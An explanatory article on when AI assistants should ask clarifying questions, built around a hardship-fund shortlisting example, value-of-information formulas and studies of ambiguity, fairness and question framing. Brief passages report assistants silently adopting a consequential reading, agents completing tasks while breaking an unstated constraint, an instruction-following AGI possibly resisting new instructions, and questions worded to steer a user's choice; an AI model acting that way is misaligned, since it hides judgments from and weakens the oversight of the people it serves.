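# Clarifying Questions and the Value Judgments in Interpreting Instructions

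## What is asking supposed to settle?

A clarifying question is one an AI assistant asks its user to find out what an instruction means or to get a detail it left out. Assistants built on large language models often have reason to ask, because people write short instructions and leave much unsaid. Much of this is trivial, but some of it concerns what matters, and an assistant that fills those gaps on its own makes a value judgment on the user's behalf. Writers on AI safety have proposed that the assistant ask instead, leaving the judgment to the user. Critics doubt that asking actually does leave the judgment to the user.

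### A hardship fund

Suppose a foundation runs a hardship fund that makes small grants to households in financial trouble. Three hundred applications have come in, and the director tells an assistant to "shortlist the twenty strongest applications". The director is the principal, meaning the person or body whose instructions the assistant is supposed to carry out.

Her instruction has at least two readings, meaning specific things she could be asking for. "Strongest" may mean greatest need, in which case a family facing eviction belongs near the top, even if its debts are far larger than any grant the fund could make. It may instead mean best use of the money, and the family then probably loses its place to a courier who needs a cheap van repair and will be earning again within the week. The two shortlists might share only a few names.

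Context often settles which reading is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of someone who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. Raw meat would annoy the customer in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. If the fund had published criteria that ranked applicants by need, the assistant could follow them without asking anyone. If it has none, and past rounds support both readings, choosing between them requires a view about what a hardship fund is for. This is an interpretive value judgment, meaning a choice between readings that depends on a view of what matters and that language and context do not settle.

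### Ambiguous, underspecified or undecided

An instruction is ambiguous when its words fit two or more distinct readings, and underspecified when it leaves out a detail that the task needs. In everyday speech people call both "ambiguous", but philosophers of language distinguish them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when a man with three sisters says he will visit "one of my sisters", his meaning is clear, but he hasn't specified which sister. A strict linguist might say that "strongest" likewise has one meaning, high on some scale, and that the director didn't specify the scale.

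AI researchers tend to distinguish ambiguous requests from underspecified ones by whether the task can be completed. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, a request is ambiguous if each valid interpretation leads to a different but potentially complete answer, and underspecified if nobody can complete the task without the missing information. "Strongest" is ambiguous by this test, since either reading yields a full list of twenty. This usage suits the director's problem better than the linguist's usage does, because either list would look finished to her. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), which sorts unclear questions into types, has a class for expressions whose perspective is undetermined, and "strongest" fits that class fairly well.

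The same example also shows underspecification. To judge the best use of the money, the assistant needs to know how large a grant each household would get, and the director has not said. She can supply that figure from a budget without making a judgment about what matters. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) says that an ambiguous request leaves open which problem the user is posing, while an underspecified one poses the problem clearly but omits something needed to solve it. It adds that ambiguity tends to be easier to notice, because the competing readings are there in the request, whereas an omission leaves no trace and a model can silently fill in a value. That seems too hopeful for a word like "strongest", because an assistant that takes it to mean "neediest" from the start may never notice another reading.

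The difference affects what agents do. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents instructions in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing, and compared the results with those from full instructions. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to request information. When a constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more often than they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke that constraint. If the director forgets to mention that relatives of staff are ineligible, she should expect to get a tidy shortlist promptly but be unable to use it because it includes relatives.

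The director may also not know which reading she wants, in which case there is no intention for a question to uncover. So far we have assumed that she had a settled intention and expressed it badly. Abbaschian (2026) calls this encoding ambiguity, where a meaning is put into a form that permits another reading, in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. But perhaps she wrote "strongest" because that is what people say about applications, and has never considered whether the evicted family should come before the courier.

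*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formally models what a user wants as a set of requirements that only grows during a conversation. The user can state only what is already in the set. A new requirement enters it when the assistant asks about that specific point or shows the user something that satisfies it. A user who has not formed a view on tone cannot answer "What kind of tone do you want?", but seeing a draft that is too intimate may help. The researchers tested language models on simulated users, which are language models standing in for people. When instructed to support this kind of discovery, Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options instead and improved. Because the simulated users were built to be unable to answer, these results are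 little evidence of how often real people are in that state, but they suggest that open questions work poorly for people who are.

### Ask, assume, or assume aloud

Faced with "strongest", the assistant has three courses.

The assistant can ask, "Do you mean the applicants in greatest need, or those for whom a grant would do the most good?" The director then has to read the question and reply, which delays the shortlist. She also has to know enough to answer precisely, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that a user may not, for instance when they cannot see the text the assistant is working from. The director has not read the three hundred applications, and may not realise how much the two groups differ in this batch.

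The assistant can pick a reading and produce twenty names without mentioning the choice. The list may be reasonable and still miss what the user had in mind. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) makes this point about factual questions, and notes that users may be unable to foresee which interpretation is salient to the model. Abbaschian imagines a more serious case, in which a head of state has an assistant write to a defence ministry but doesn't specify whether the action sought is preparatory or executive, because the distinction seems obvious. The assistant takes the more consequential reading, and nothing in the exchange reveals the choice. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, hold that a helpful assistant should ask rather than make such hidden assumptions, but they found that the models they tested seldom asked.

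The assistant can also state an assumption and go on: "I have taken 'strongest' to mean greatest need; tell me if you meant something else." The director gets her list at once and can still object, but if she is busy and already has twenty names in front of her, she may let the assumption pass. Alternatively, the assistant can give her two lists, each labelled with its reading of "strongest". This still leaves the choice to her but shows her the result of each reading, which may be the most useful thing the assistant could do if she is undecided.

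### "Do what I mean and check"

The idea that an AI system should consult its user predates current assistants. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a reference page on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes a system that carries out orders of limited scope and can query its user before and during the work. According to the page, an ambiguity must be "successfully identified as ambiguous" before the system can ask about it.

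Seth Herd (2024) made this idea more central in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Herd expects developers to give their first AGI the goal of following instructions, or more exactly to "do what I mean and check", which spares them from specifying human values precisely. The system needs to know roughly what people usually mean by what they say, as language models already do, and it checks before doing anything major. Herd compares it to a good employee who, when first asked for a report, confirms which report it will be, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. The employee also doesn't clear the boss's diary without asking, even when quite sure that the boss deep down wants a holiday.

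In the comments on his earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* ("DWIM" stands for "do what I mean"), he wrote that the system should first infer what the principal means. It should then check with the principal if the expected consequences pass a threshold the principal has set, or if it has conflicting models of what the principal might mean. He thought that systems that infer a person's values from behaviour were clumsy compared with asking. He added that people do not yet know what they want in the long run, and that he would rather they worked it out for themselves.

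In 2025 he revisited the plan and described four problems with it. A system focused on completing its current instruction might resist a new one. Someone has to decide whose instructions count. Instruction-following AGI could spread to many fallible or malicious people. Training that mixes obedience with other aims has unpredictable effects. He still thought the plan might be the best realistic option. He did not list the problem of how the system would recognise an instruction that needs checking, presumably because he regarded checking as the easy part. In discussion with readers, he described a short summary of what the AI intends to do and a request for approval as "pretty trivial overhead". He also argued that the approach tolerates error because the principal can explain as much as they like and the AI can ask for clarification "as much as it thinks it needs to".

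One commenter replied that this only appears to avoid the problem of values. People want a system that does what they mean, and what they mean depends on what they value, so the target is whatever the principal's values imply. A system that understood those values perfectly and was motivated to act on them would be functionally the same as one that held them. Another reader thought this was too simple, since there may be no single set of values to understand. Someone who repeatedly tries and fails to quit smoking can be read as really wanting to quit or as really wanting to smoke, and no policy satisfies both readings.

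Herd conceded that getting it exactly right would require a perfect understanding of people's values, and relied instead on tolerance of error. This seems the right position for him to take. The assistant would have to know how the director weighs need against usefulness to read "strongest" correctly without asking, but to ask, it only has to know that she might care about the difference. The dispute is over how much it must understand about her to recognize that. In the discussion attached to the Arbital page, one participant doubted that any system could carry out instructions well unless it could predict its user about as accurately as a system that never asked. His opponent answered that a machine could plausibly learn to make a burrito, and to report any large side effects for approval, long before it could predict everything people would think about making burritos.

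### The argument in four steps

The case for asking, as an answer to the problem of value judgments, comes to this:

1. The words of an instruction and its context leave several readings open.
2. Choosing between those readings takes a judgment about what matters.
3. If the assistant asks, the principal chooses.
4. So the assistant makes no such judgment.

The hardship fund example is built to satisfy steps 1 and 2. Step 3 holds if the director replies and already has a view to report. If she is undecided, she forms a view on the spot as she reads the assistant's question. The objection is to step 4. Before the director can choose, the assistant has to decide when to ask, which readings to offer and how to word them. These are procedural judgments, about how to ask rather than what the instruction means, but according to the objection they bring back the question of what matters.

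An assistant first has to decide whether to ask at all. "Strongest" is not the only unclear part of the director's instruction. She has not said whether a late application counts, whether two requests from one household are one application, or whether she wants the twenty in order. An assistant that raised all of this would be a nuisance. If it asks about "strongest" and guesses the rest, it has ranked these questions by importance, which requires some idea of what is important to the director or to the applicants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that designers of mixed-initiative systems, in which person and program can each take the lead, have long treated when and what to ask as decisions in their own right. Herd's threshold does not remove the decision, because even if the principal sets it as a standing instruction, the assistant still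 has to estimate which actions pass it.

The question "Greatest need or best use of the money?" leaves out the households that have waited longest, those with the most children, and those with the best-documented claims. The director may not think of them either. An assistant can offer only the readings it finds, and these are fewer than exist. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) shows this by distinguishing all the valid answers to a question from those a given model knows and can produce. Someone who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* may mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one, and a model that knows only one of them can't ask which is meant. On a standard set of ambiguous questions, even the strongest model tested found substantially fewer valid answers on average than existed. Those questions were factual and had an answer key, but there is no answer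 key for the meaning of "strongest".

The wording matters too. "Should I put the most desperate families first, or the ones where the money goes furthest?" offers the same two readings as "Should I favour the applicants we can actually help, or the ones with the biggest debts?" The director might well answer them differently. Arbital lists not manipulating the user among the standard difficulties of querying, along with deciding what to query first.

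A defender can reply that the assistant is not making the judgment described in step 2. It never decides whether need outranks usefulness. It predicts what the director would want to be asked about, and it can do that without sharing the director's concerns. This reply is fair, and it means the objection does not show that asking is pointless. But the objection still defeats the strong conclusion that asking leaves the assistant with no judgment about what matters. That conclusion fails if the assistant drops even one reading because it seemed unimportant.

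The weak conclusion is that asking leaves the assistant with fewer such judgments, or less serious ones. Herd needs only this conclusion, and the hardship fund example gives it some support. A director who gets a slightly slanted question at least learns that there was a choice and can answer "neither", whereas she may never find out if she is simply given a shortlist. But saying nothing is the easiest alternative to improve on, so asking also has to be compared with stating an assumption. If an undecided director takes whichever option the question makes more attractive, she and her trustees will afterwards regard the choice as hers. Had the assistant written "I have taken 'strongest' to mean greatest need", everyone could see who made the judgment. Whether the weak conclusion survives this comparison depends on how good assistants are at choosing their questions and how people respond to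 them.

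## How can an assistant work out whether a question is worth asking?

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve what the assistant does next by enough to justify interrupting the user. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information, and by the early 1960s they were using a formula for it to decide whether an experiment was worth running. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned the formula into a procedure for AI assistants.

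### The rule

Let θ stand for what the principal wants. The assistant doesn't know θ, but it has a belief b(θ), which is the probability it gives to each possibility. The utility U(θ, a) is how well an action a turns out if θ is what the principal wants. If the assistant acts at once, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summing over every θ.

Now suppose it asks a question q and hears the answer y. It revises its belief to b_y and chooses again, with an expected utility of V(b_y). It can't know beforehand which answer will come, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability:

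V_post(b, q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y), summing over every y.

The value of information from asking a question q is VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b). The assistant should ask q if VoI(q) exceeds c, the burden the question places on the principal. If it has several possible questions, it asks the one whose VoI exceeds c by the most, and continues until no remaining question's VoI exceeds c.

A simple version is enough for the hardship fund. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, and L the loss if it is. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of p × L. If the director's answer would settle the matter, asking would reduce the expected loss to zero, so the question is worth p × L and the assistant should ask when p × L > c.

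Suppose the assistant thinks the director probably means greatest need, but sees a 20% chance that she means best use of the money. Answering a question would take her perhaps 10 minutes. If the list is wrong, she has to send it back and go through another, which would take perhaps 40. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes. This is less than the 10 minutes for a question, so the assistant should assume she means greatest need.

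But by the time she notices, the fund may have turned away applicants who belonged on the list. If the assistant puts their loss at 6, the total loss is 10 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, so it should ask. If it then reads the fund's annual report, which is mostly about need, and lowers its estimate of the chance of error to 5%, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. It should then assume after all, even though it still counts the applicants' losses in full.

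People can't always give a full answer. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) worked out when a robot that has failed at a task should act on its own diagnosis and when it should ask a person what went wrong. They assign a loss of 1 to the right repair, 10 more to a wrong repair, and 3 to a question. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. A robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two options break even at about 59%. If the loss from a question is only 1, the break-even point rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. Similarly, if the director could answer only half the time, a question would remove only half of the expected loss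 of 2.0 and would just break even.

The formula also assumes that θ exists before the assistant asks. If the director is undecided, p has no clear meaning. One could define p as the chance that she would reject the guess after thinking it over, but then the question's value depends on how well she thinks once prompted.

The assistant should also compare asking with stating its assumption and going ahead. Suppose the director would catch a wrong assumption half the time before it did any harm. Stating the assumption would then reduce the expected loss of guessing from 2.0 to about 1.0. Asking also carries a loss of 1, so it is no longer clearly better.

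### Facts and judgments

The chance of error is the closest of these inputs to a fact. It is a prediction about what the director would say, and anyone who kept a record of such predictions could check how often they came true. The hours she spends on rework are also a fact. A question takes time and can irritate her, and researchers have measured some of these effects (see "What does asking too often cost?").

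The 6 for the applicants depends partly on a value judgment. Someone might estimate how much worse off a household is without a grant, but they can't measure whether the assistant should count that loss at all, or how many hours of the director's time it equals. Let w be the weight the assistant gives to the applicants' losses, where 1 means in full. At a 20% chance of error, it should ask if 0.2 × (4 + 6w) is greater than 1, which is true whenever w is above one sixth. The decision therefore depends on whether the assistant gives those losses more than a small weight. At a 5% chance of error, w would have to be above about 2.7, so the assistant shouldn't ask even if it counts the losses in full.

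Calling the applicants "wrongly" excluded is also a judgment. If the director meant best use of the money but gets a list based on need, the courier loses his grant and the evicted family gains one. The figure of 6 includes his loss but not their gain, which makes sense if the director's intention determines who ought to get the money. An assistant that cared equally about every household might find that the gains and losses nearly cancel. It would then be back at 0.8 and wouldn't ask.

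Published versions of the rule fix these numbers in advance. Dong and colleagues define utility by how well an action fits what the user wants, so a loss to anyone else counts only if the user cares about it. In their experiments, correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 and correctly diagnosing a patient was worth 10, while each question usually subtracted 0.01 or 0.05. The researchers had to choose some values, and few people would object to ranking a diagnosis above a guessing game, but the ten-to-one ratio they chose determines how many questions a patient has to answer.

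### Doubt without stakes

Many systems decide when to ask by measuring only how unsure the assistant is. One example is INTENT-SIM, which Zhang and Choi (2025) introduced in *Clarify When Necessary*. Given a request, the language model writes a clarifying question, then answers it ten times as a simulated user, with some randomness. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The share of answers in each group, pᵢ, serves as the probability of that intention, and the score is the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread out.

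When asked how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the model wrote a question about whether the user meant awards or nominations. Eight in ten simulated answers were "awards", which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", the answers split 60 to 40 between the back of a car and a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits.

The director's instruction, with its 80 to 20 split between need and best use, also scores 0.72. The score is the same whether the harm from a mistake is 4 or 10, although the assistant should assume at 4 and ask at 10. Zhang and Choi recognise that high stakes may call for more questions and urgent tasks for fewer. They handle this with an "interaction budget", the percentage of requests the assistant may ask about, and the most doubtful requests get the questions. Suppose the director also tells the assistant to "tidy up" a routine email,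 which could mean four or five things. If the budget allows only one question, the assistant will ask about the email, even if a mistake on the other instruction would do more harm.

INTENT-SIM separates two kinds of uncertainty that simpler measures combine. A model's uncertainty may come from an ambiguous request or from a lack of knowledge that would remain under any reading, and asking the user a question helps only with ambiguity. Zhang and Choi tested the method on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models, all now several generations old. In four of six combinations of model and task, it was the best of four methods at identifying requests where clarification would improve the response. However, its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated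 answers also all respond to a question that the model wrote, so a reading the model failed to identify adds nothing to the entropy.

A confidence threshold, under which the assistant keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure, also doesn't account for stakes. Dong and colleagues compare this rule with a value-of-information assistant in two guessing games where each question carries a penalty of 0.05. In the medical game, an assistant with a 90% threshold would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information assistant asked four more and settled on constipation. In the animal game, the value-of-information assistant stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% sure. With the threshold, it would have asked nine more questions to reach the same answer.

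The researchers picked these examples, but the wider results mostly agree with them. By their count, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which also covered flight booking and online shopping. It did badly when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96 on the guessing games, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0. Presumably the method overestimated how much its questions would help.

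### How people weigh doubt against cost

If people already decide roughly as the rule recommends, an assistant that followed it would at least behave as they expect. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether people do decide this way. In one, 125 participants chose replies for characters such as a bartender whose customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only the cocktails, list only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer was after. The researchers made the customer either equally likely to want each kind of drink or almost certain to want one kind. They also varied the effort of giving a full answer by putting either four or eight drinks on the menu.

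With eight drinks on the menu, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, being unsure made no clear difference to how often they asked, and unsure participants tended to recite the whole menu instead.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much someone expects to lose by taking the best available action now instead of acting with full information. It equals the value of a question that is certain to remove all the uncertainty. In their model, the probability of asking rises with expected regret. When they fitted the model to the participants' choices, the estimates implied an expected regret of 0.32 for an unsure bartender with a long menu and 0.17 for a fairly sure one. With a short menu it was 0.11 for both, because listing four drinks is safe and takes little effort. The model closely matched how often people asked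 questions but was less accurate in predicting which partial list they chose.

The director's assistant can hand over both shortlists, which is the equivalent of reciting the menu. If the director loses 0.5 by reading a second list, this is better than asking a question (a loss of 1) or guessing (an expected loss of 2.0).

The other experiment is closer to an assistant's situation because it used orders. The researchers recruited 120 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. Participants read short scenes. In one, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open a particular cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. Mistakes were trivial in some scenes, like opening the wrong cabinet, and serious in others, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

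Going from no doubt to a little raised the rating for asking by about 20 points. More doubt raised it no further, although people became steadily less willing to just act. Higher stakes raised the rating by about 4.5 points, so the stakes mattered in these scenes, but much less than whether there was any doubt. The rule multiplies doubt by the stakes, which implies that doubt should matter more when the stakes are high. The evidence for this is good in the bartender experiment but weak here, where a little doubt added 21 points in the high-stakes scenes and 19 in the low-stakes ones.

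The choices were imagined, and the instructions told participants that they shared the friend's goals, so nobody had to decide whether a stranger's losses counted. Tsvilodub and colleagues also did not extend their model to the experiment with orders. They see "no obvious common currency" for comparing the time wasted by a tedious answer with a broken door, which may be irreversible. The assistant has the same difficulty comparing the director's afternoon with the courier's van.

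### When the assistant is confidently wrong

An assistant that follows the rule has to estimate p itself. Suppose the true chance of error is 20% and the assistant puts it at 5%. With a loss of 10, a question is worth 2.0, but the assistant calculates 0.5 and goes ahead without asking. Giving more weight to the stakes doesn't help much, because an assistant this confident would ask only if the loss exceeded 20. If it never noticed a second reading, its estimate of p is zero and no loss is large enough to make it ask. It also gets no warning, because the warning would have come from the director's answer to the question it didn't ask.

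This could affect every step of Dong and colleagues' procedure. The language model estimates probabilities, generates possible answers to a question, and then estimates the probabilities again given each answer. When the researchers compared the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right, the match was reasonable for animals but worse for medical diagnoses, where they had set the stakes ten times higher.

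Extra reading material can add to the problem. When Su and Cardie gave models supporting passages along with a question, the models asked for clarification less often. Most of the drop was on clear questions, which didn't need clarification, but the models also asked slightly less often about ambiguous ones. A director who attaches the files from past rounds, which support both readings, may therefore make the assistant slightly less likely to ask.

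Pathak and Krishna tested six open models that handle both images and text on simulated robot failures whose causes they had planted. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether a diagnosis was right. In half of the cases where the prompt was varied, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the start reduced how often the models chose it from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models also did not adjust how often they asked questions when the penalty for asking changed fourfold. When they did ask, one answer raised their accuracy from no better than always naming the most common cause to 70–81%.

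Better confidence estimates would not be enough if the model then ignored the downside of asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this behavior in seven language models. The models could answer multiple-choice questions themselves or give up points to consult an expert. They were asking for the answer rather than the user's meaning, but the trade-off is similar. All seven consulted more often when they were less confident. Yet they still consulted in between 21% and 94% of trials when the penalty was so large that even a correct expert answer scored below a wrong answer of their own. The models could almost always tell which of two numbers was larger, but when they were given the accuracies and penalties and had to work out the better choice themselves, they were right only 59% to 69% of the time.

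One remedy is to take the decision away from the model. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing it on the model's measured accuracy and on explicit costs. In a separate trivia test by You and colleagues, an external rule that made the choice by calculation scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices did. The rule did just as well using a model's average accuracy on earlier questions as using the model's confidence on the current one.

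That works for trivia because the earlier questions have known answers, but nobody has a record of what a few hundred fund directors meant by "strongest". An assistant could build one from its own past work, but every wrong guess that a director didn't notice would be recorded as correct.

### People with unusual preferences

An assistant that has never worked for the director has to estimate p, and the obvious source is what other people usually mean. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) examines how this affects users who differ from the majority.

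In their model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences about the output. Users belong to one of two groups. In one group the typical member wants "no" on every point, and in the other "yes" on every point. Individuals differ from their group's type, because each preference flips independently with some probability below one half, called the noise rate. The assistant knows the size of the groups and the noise rate, but not which group a user is in. It can ask about k of the preferences and has to guess the other n − k. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

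U = n − k − B,

so a question costs the user as much as a wrong guess.

To maximise average utility, the assistant works out which group the user probably belongs to and fills every gap with that group's typical answer. If the groups are equal in size and there is little noise, one question is usually enough to identify the group. If the noise rate is close to one half, answers reveal so little that it's often better not to ask. If 90% of users belong to one group and there are only three or six preferences, the assistant should not ask, whatever the noise rate.

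A simple case with six preferences and no noise shows why. An assistant that asks nothing and treats everyone as a member of the majority gives nine users in ten the full 6. It gives the tenth user 0, because every guess is wrong, so the average is 5.4. Asking one question would reveal each user's group and give everybody 5. Since that is lower than 5.4, the assistant doesn't ask. This is the same calculation as for the hardship fund, with p = 0.1, L = 6 and c = 1.

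The bad guesses fall on the same people every time. Users might accept this as a reasonable gamble if they fell on a different person each time. Suppose nine directors in ten use "strongest" to mean the greatest need. The director who means the best use of the money gets the wrong shortlist every round, and the rule gives the assistant no reason to ask her. Park and colleagues add that unusual preferences may correlate with characteristics such as income, race or gender.

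Maximising the average is itself a choice, so the researchers replaced it with a family of welfare measures:

W(k) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[Σ U^(1−γ)], summing over users,

where E means the expected value and γ is the degree of aversion to inequality. If γ is 0, this is the ordinary sum of utilities. As γ grows, a gain to someone badly off counts for more, and in the limit only the worst-off matter. In the example with six preferences, a γ of 0.5 is enough to reverse the result. Welfare per user is 4.41 without the question and 4.47 with it. Aversion to inequality can also change how the assistant guesses. It may mix the two groups' typical answers, much as a shortlist could include some of the neediest households and some that would make the best use of a grant.

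The researchers then used real preferences, from a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and the assistant's task was to classify all ten correctly. It asked about the most informative kinds first and guessed the most likely answers for the others. Each question lowered utility by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. With no aversion to inequality, the best number of questions was 4. It rose to 9 when γ was 5 and to all 10 when γ was 10. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility but favoured people with common tastes, while asking all ten gave everyone the same utility of 7.

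The exact numbers deserve some caution because the experiment assumes that everyone likes exactly two kinds. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" ten times would make two mistakes per person and give everyone 8. That is as equal as the result of asking ten questions, and better for everyone. For an assistant that guesses in this particular way, the experiment supports the claim that the best number of questions depends on aversion to inequality. It does not show that ten questions is the best anyone could do for people with unusual tastes.

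More aversion to inequality does not always mean more questions, either. With 25 preferences, two equal groups and a noise rate of 10%, Park and colleagues found that the best number of questions was 4 when γ was 2, 6 when γ was 5, and only 2 when γ was 10. In this model, a user ends up with zero if all the assistant's remaining guesses are wrong, however many questions came first. An extremely inequality-averse assistant tries only to avoid that outcome, so it asks few questions, because 23 remaining guesses are less likely to all be wrong than 5. The best number does not fall in the sushi data, because questions there take so little away from the user that asking about everything leaves everyone well above zero.

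The model assumes that the assistant knows exactly how preferences are distributed, that a question is equally burdensome to every user, and that users know what they want. Someone also has to choose γ. The inequality in the model is between users of the assistant, so an assistant could be perfectly fair between directors who mean need and directors who mean usefulness while giving no weight to the three hundred households.

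### Using the principal's own weights

A defender of asking could reply that the assistant doesn't have to make any of these judgments. It can use the director's weights in the rule, counting the applicants' losses as heavily as she would. The decision whether to ask then reflects her values rather than the assistant's.

To do this, the assistant must already know how much she would mind a deserving household going without a grant, compared with losing an hour of her own time, and how much she minds interruptions. It also needs U(θ, a) for each reading, meaning how bad a needs-based list would seem to her if she meant best use of the money, and how bad a best-use list would seem if she meant need. These judgments are close to what it was going to ask about, since a director who would be appalled to leave out the evicted family probably meant need. The assistant has to know what each kind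 of director cares about, and how much, even though it doesn't have to know which kind she is.

Rough knowledge of her values is often enough. At a 20% chance of error, the assistant only has to know that she would give the applicants' losses more than a sixth of their full weight, and almost anyone who runs a hardship fund would. Closer to the threshold, the assistant's guess about her values determines whether it asks her the question, and if it guesses wrong, she has no way of knowing.

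The assistant could ask her for the weights, but that question would also burden her, and whether it is worth asking depends on the weights the assistant doesn't yet have. She could give them once, as a standing instruction that covers many tasks, if principals can write such instructions well (see "Can the principal set the rules for being asked?"). Until she does, the assistant has to start from a default that comes from its developer or its training.

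Even perfect knowledge of the director's weights would not settle whether the assistant should use them. If she cared nothing for the applicants, the expected loss would return to 0.8. The assistant would then guess instead of asking, and the households would bear most of the loss from a mistake. One can defend this on the ground that the fund and the instruction are hers, but that defence takes a position on whose losses count. A developer who builds the principal's weights into the rule adopts that position for every applicant to every fund that uses the assistant.

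## Who decides which readings are offered?

The value-of-information rule can only choose among questions someone has already thought of, and the assistant is usually the one who thinks of them. When the assistant asks the director of the hardship fund whether "strongest" means greatest need or best use of the money, it has already decided which differences between shortlists she will hear about.

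### A question as a division of the possibilities

In the 1980s, the philosophers of language Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed an account of questions that makes this decision easy to see. On their account, a question divides the possible states of the world into groups that don't overlap. Two states are in the same group if the same complete answer is true in both. For example, "Is it raining?" makes two groups and puts drizzle in the same one as a downpour, while "How hard is it raining?" separates them.

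Suppose the director wants either need or best use to decide the ranking, and may or may not also want the twenty names spread across the regions the fund serves. That makes four possibilities for what she wants. If the assistant asks "Need or best use?" and she says "need", it can rule out the two best-use possibilities, but it still doesn't know whether she wants the names spread across regions. If seventeen of the twenty neediest households live in one city, she will get seventeen names from that city, even though she answered truthfully and the assistant did what she said.

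The question "Should the names be spread across regions?" divides the same four possibilities the other way, without separating need from best use. Four possibilities can be grouped in 15 ways, including the one that keeps them all together and so involves no question. Ten can be grouped in 115,975 ways. No assistant can consider every grouping, so it has to start from some idea of which differences are worth asking about.

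Every clarifying question groups some possible readings together. This does no harm when the director wouldn't care about the difference between them, such as whether the surnames are in capitals, but the assistant has to judge which differences matter to her.

The value-of-information rule doesn't correct for a difference the assistant has missed. Suppose there is really a 30% chance that the director wants a regional spread, and that a list without one would lose 10, as much as the other mistake. Asking about regions would be worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, compared with 2.0 for asking about need and best use. But an assistant that has never thought of regions puts that chance at zero, so it asks the less valuable question. Her reply won't correct this, because the standard way to revise a probability is to multiply it, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

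The assistant could set aside some probability, say 10%, for "something I haven't thought of". This would stop it from being certain that the right reading is among those it has considered. But it can't estimate how bad its shortlist would be under a reading it can't describe, so it has no loss to multiply by the 10%.

### What people do with a list

None of this would matter much if the director replied, "Need, but don't give me twenty names from the same city." Survey researchers have tested something similar by asking the same question in a closed version, with a list of answers, and an open version, which people answer in their own words.

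The best-known comparisons come from the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. They asked people what is the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When they offered a list of answers that included "to think for themselves", 61.5% of people chose it. Without a list, 4.6% mentioned it.

Pew Research Center's *questionnaire design* (2020), a guide to writing surveys, describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it when asked without a list. Voters who heard the list could still give an answer that wasn't on it, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those who weren't read the list.

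So most of the people who would have said something else apparently settled for an item on the list, which is a problem for the director's regions. But the open answers weren't necessarily the true ones, because a list can remind people of what they care about as well as distract them from it. Someone who says "be independent" may recognise "think for themselves" as a better way of putting it, and a voter who first thinks of a candidate's character may decide, once reminded, that the economy mattered more. We can't tell from the two versions which happened, only that the choice of version changed a large share of the answers.

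The director also has more reason to object than a voter surveyed by phone, because she will have to defend the shortlist to her trustees, while the interviewer's list has no consequences for the voter. She would probably volunteer a missing reading more than 8% of the time, though nobody has measured this.

The stakes are higher in medicine. Markus Reuber, Merran Toerien and colleagues studied recordings of consultations in British neurology clinics using conversation analysis, which examines how people take turns and respond to one another. Instead of recommending a treatment, neurologists sometimes listed options and let the patient choose, which the researchers call option-listing. Doctors and patients nearly always agreed afterwards that the patient had been given a choice. They mostly agreed even when the doctor had adapted the list to get the patient to accept the doctor's own recommendation.

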